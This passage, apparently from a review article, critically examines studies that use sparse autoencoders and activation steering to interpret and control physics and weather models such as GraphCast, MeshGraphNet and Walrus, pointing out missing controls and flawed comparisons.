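At every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the cyclone latent's value by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5 and left the other latents unchanged. Larger factors strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and smaller factors did the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path, except that a factor of 1.5 caused unphysical runaway growth. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

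They then checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Mass conservation and the balance between air pressure and the weight of the air held approximately for all but the extreme settings. A more specific test uses the winds around the eye, where the inward push of the pressure must balance the forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

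Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye requires the pressure surface to rise outward by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 60 metres per second at the same distance requires 7.8 metres per kilometre, so 20% more wind requires a slope about 40% steeper. GraphCast's altered storms stayed close to this relationship at intermediate settings.

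This shows that the latent's direction can make a storm stronger without making it unrealistic. It is weaker evidence that the latent contains a physically correct concept of a cyclone. Eight more layers follow, and GraphCast then processes its own altered forecast many times, so it may turn a crude disturbance into plausible weather. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility themselves.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added controls that the original study lacked. Using the same autoencoder, they changed latents associated with convection (rising warm air) and with vorticity at low altitude. For a latent with value f, they used

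f′ = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

where f_normal is the latent's usual value at that place and time of year without a storm. If f is 5 and f_normal is 2, setting α to 0 gives 2 and setting it to 2 gives 8. Across seven cyclones, returning the convection latent to normal removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) from the predicted fall in central pressure, and the vorticity latent removed 3.0. Unrelated latents that fired about as often removed less than 0.1. The content of the two latents therefore matters, not just the fact that someone has altered a latent.

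GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast cyclones intensify, so Gu and Last also tried to correct its forecasts by amplifying these latents. With the best α for each storm, amplifying the convection latent reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%. The best α can't be known before a storm, so they also chose α using only the other six storms and compared the result with a standard statistical correction that adds the average error of those six.

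| Forecast | Median pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection latent amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity latent amplified | 2.5 |
| Statistical correction | 2.3 |

The convection latent now made the forecasts worse, while the vorticity latent did almost as well as the simple correction. Both methods use ERA5 as their target, but its central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so a smaller error against ERA5 doesn't mean an accurate forecast of the real storm.

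Some latents fire at the same mesh nodes wherever the weather patterns are, even if researchers rotate all the input fields by 90 degrees of longitude. MacMillan and Ouellette had called these latents grid-locked and considered them undesirable. But Gu and Last found that removing one of them increased the global error in a standard pressure-height measure by 19% in a two-day forecast. Removing a latent that was tied to land and covered a similar area had almost no effect.

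A latent can thus be important without representing anything in the atmosphere, although many other grid-locked latents had much smaller effects. Gu and Last suggest that such latents help carry information between regions, but a first test found no evidence for this. A more mundane explanation is that later layers rely on a roughly constant signal at those nodes, so setting it to zero disrupts them as deleting a bias would. Replacing the latent with its average value instead of zero would help distinguish between these explanations.

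### Flow around a cylinder

A fluid flowing past a cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides. MeshGraphNet predicts such flows much faster than a numerical solver. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a ReLU autoencoder, with an L1 penalty, on MeshGraphNet's activations. They selected the most prominent latents, summed their values at each node and tested whether the nodes with the highest totals were among the 10% with the highest vorticity.

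The F1 score was 0.60 for two ways of selecting latents and 0.55 for a third. Choosing the nodes with the longest activation vectors, which requires no autoencoder, also scored 0.55. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, scored 0.49, and random nodes scored 0.09. The autoencoder's advantage is therefore small, and one of its three versions only equals the simplest baseline, although Hu and Liu write that it does better. Adding up latents also can't show whether each one has a single meaning. Their maps of three individual latents, which occupy different parts of the flow, are more relevant to that question but are only examples.

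Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) later used the same kind of autoencoder for steering in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*. Predictions of a regular flow can contain the right vortices at the wrong time, because small timing errors accumulate. They tried to shift the vortices in time without retraining MeshGraphNet. To do this, they looked for pairs of latents that oscillate at the same frequency, with one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Such a pair behaves like (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the position in the cycle, so rotating it moves the oscillation forwards or backwards without changing its strength. For example, a rotation of 120 degrees turns (1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.87), a shift of a third of a cycle.

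Hu and colleagues tried to move the flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. Each latent has a value at every node, so they first reduced the changing map of those values to eight spatial patterns, then rotated the patterns' strengths by an angle that could vary smoothly over time. They applied the same procedure to PCA components and the raw coordinates, and also tried three simpler edits to the latents.

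| Method | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of latents | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of PCA components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw coordinates | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to latents | 0.0% |
| Multiplying latents by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing latents at a constant value | −494.1% |

Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final test. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, since even the worst setting for latents achieved 21.3%, more than the best for PCA. A more serious problem is that the autoencoder has 1,024 latents to choose pairs from, while the other two methods have 128 dimensions. Testing an autoencoder with random atoms would show how much of the advantage comes from having more candidates.

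The results for the simple edits are also less informative than they look. The optimised multiplier scored −118.6%, which suggests that the optimisation failed, because multiplying latents by one would leave the flow unchanged and score 0%. The target was MeshGraphNet's own prediction shifted by eight frames, so relabelling the frames would have matched it perfectly. The experiment shows that rotating latents can partly control the timing of one flow, but not yet that this is a useful way to correct it. After steering, the remaining error was still 99% of the typical size of the target values, down from about 115%.

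### Learned activation functions

All the autoencoders so far give every latent the same type of activation function. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, argues that this suits the atmosphere badly, because weather patterns can set in suddenly or level off. Cheon's KAN-SAE replaces the shared ReLU with a separate smooth curve for each latent, shaped by nine learned numbers. The name comes from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which also learn their activation functions. Cheon compared KAN-SAE with an otherwise identical ReLU autoencoder on SONNY, a small weather transformer.

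| Measure | KAN-SAE | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents, out of 1,024 | 975 | 566 |
| Variance explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Median correlation between latents | 0.076 | 0.092 |

The first row defines "live" differently for the two models. A ReLU latent counts as live if it ever activates, but a KAN-SAE latent counts as live if the largest of its nine numbers exceeds a threshold that Cheon chose after looking at their distribution. The comparison also omits TopK and the known remedies for dead latents, which might have removed much of the difference.

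It is also unclear whether KAN-SAE's codes are sparse. Cheon reports that the sum of the latents' absolute values is 24% lower and concludes that fewer latents are active. This doesn't follow, because 1,000 latents with value 0.1 have a smaller sum than 15 latents with value 10. Cheon doesn't report the number of active latents, which would settle the question.

In the most striking example, a KAN-SAE latent peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave in Europe. Its activity was centred two degrees from the event's centre, while the ReLU autoencoder's best match was 51 degrees away. For Typhoon Mangkhut, both autoencoders had a latent within three degrees. Cheon attributes the difference to a threshold that ReLU can't express, but a ReLU with a negative bias also stays at zero until its input is large enough. KAN-SAE can also learn how steeply the value rises above the threshold. Its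 decoder adds up atoms in proportion to their latents' values, so the method still relies on the assumption of linear superposition, which the paper's title appears to reject.

Adding twice the heatwave latent's atom to SONNY's activations raised the predicted temperature by 1.42 °C on average over Europe and by more than 3 °C in places. The prediction changed little elsewhere, which makes it less likely that the addition merely disturbed the model. Adding a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control.

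### Murky physics in a larger model

Walrus is a much more ambitious network than the others. Polymathic AI, a research collaboration, trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 19 physical scenarios from fields such as astrophysics, acoustics and fluid dynamics. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) deliberately chose one of the simplest scenarios for *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and can roll up into vortices. If Walrus has latents with clear physical meanings, those meanings should be relatively easy to recognise in this flow.

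Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a TopK autoencoder on the middle block of Walrus's 40, with 32 of its 22,528 latents active per patch. There were too many latents to examine by hand, so they ranked them using enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow. For each latent, they added up its values over all patches at each time step, then calculated the rank correlation between this total and the enstrophy over time.

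In Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's reference simulation, the best latent had a correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time and recalculated the correlations. Only 1% of the shuffled correlations exceeded 0.30, compared with about 10% of the real ones (one figure caption gives 6%). They conclude that a correlation with enstrophy is not enough to identify the important latents.

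The threshold of 0.30 is probably also too low. Enstrophy changes gradually, like many quantities in a developing flow, and any two quantities that rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1 even if they are otherwise unrelated. Shuffling destroys this gradual change. A stricter test would compare the latents with the enstrophy of a different simulation, which would show how much correlation a shared trend can produce.

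Rosenfeld and Sonnewald mapped ten latents in three simulations with different viscosity or diffusion, using the latents that ranked highest across the whole dataset. Early on, at step 15, all ten marked similar parts of the flow in two of the simulations. For example, one was active in the same set of columns in both, and another between regions of high enstrophy. This agreement disappeared at later steps, and similar-looking vortices activated different latents. The third simulation showed hardly any clear patterns.

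They suggest that Walrus may smooth the flow too much, which leaves less structure to represent, or that it may spread the information over many weakly active latents. The first explanation fits their experiment poorly, because Walrus predicted only one step at a time, always starting from the numerical simulation, so its own smoothing could not accumulate. Patch size may also matter. Each patch covers 8 × 16 points of the simulation's grid, so as the flow breaks up into smaller structures, one activation vector may have to describe several of them.

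Walrus's predictions also had errors that are invisible in a picture. In the reference simulation, they contained too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tried to connect such errors with the latents but found no consistent relationship. They also can't rule out that the autoencoder, the choice of layer or the ranking caused the confusing results. Training a second autoencoder from different random weights, and another on an untrained Walrus, would narrow down the possible causes.

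In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) had reached a much more optimistic conclusion about the same network and type of flow without using an autoencoder. They averaged the activations of Walrus's last block over simulations with vortices, then subtracted the average over simulations with smooth flow. Subtracting this direction from the activations removed the vortices from a prediction, and adding it to the activations for a smooth flow created vortices.

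The second result is stronger because Walrus predicts how a flow changes from one step to the next. An intervention that suppressed all change would keep an initially smooth flow smooth, but it could not create a vortex. Fear and colleagues obtained similar control over diffusion and how fast the flow develops. They also report that directions from one physical system steer the model's predictions for others.

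The two studies are compatible. Fear and colleagues started from labelled examples of one concept, which gave them the same advantage over an autoencoder that a probe has. The studies also examined different layers, and a direction can affect the output even if no single latent matches it. In the shear-flow experiments, Fear and colleagues' "direction" has a separate vector for every position and time step, so it can store the shape and location of typical vortices. An atom with one vector for all positions can't do this. For transfer to other systems, they averaged over positions and kept a single vector, which can be compared more fairly with an atom.

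Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus simulates a physically possible disturbance or just makes its output look more like a vortex. The fluid in these simulations is incompressible, so as much fluid must flow into any small region as flows out. As a simple check, researchers could measure whether the steered predictions violate this rule more than ordinary ones do.

To connect the two studies, researchers could train an autoencoder on Walrus's last block and try to rebuild the averaged vortex direction from the autoencoder's atoms. If a few atoms were enough, the autoencoder would have captured the concept, and ranking latents by enstrophy may be a poor way to find it. If the reconstruction took hundreds of atoms, the autoencoder would have divided the activations in a way that doesn't match this physical concept, even though Walrus responds to it.
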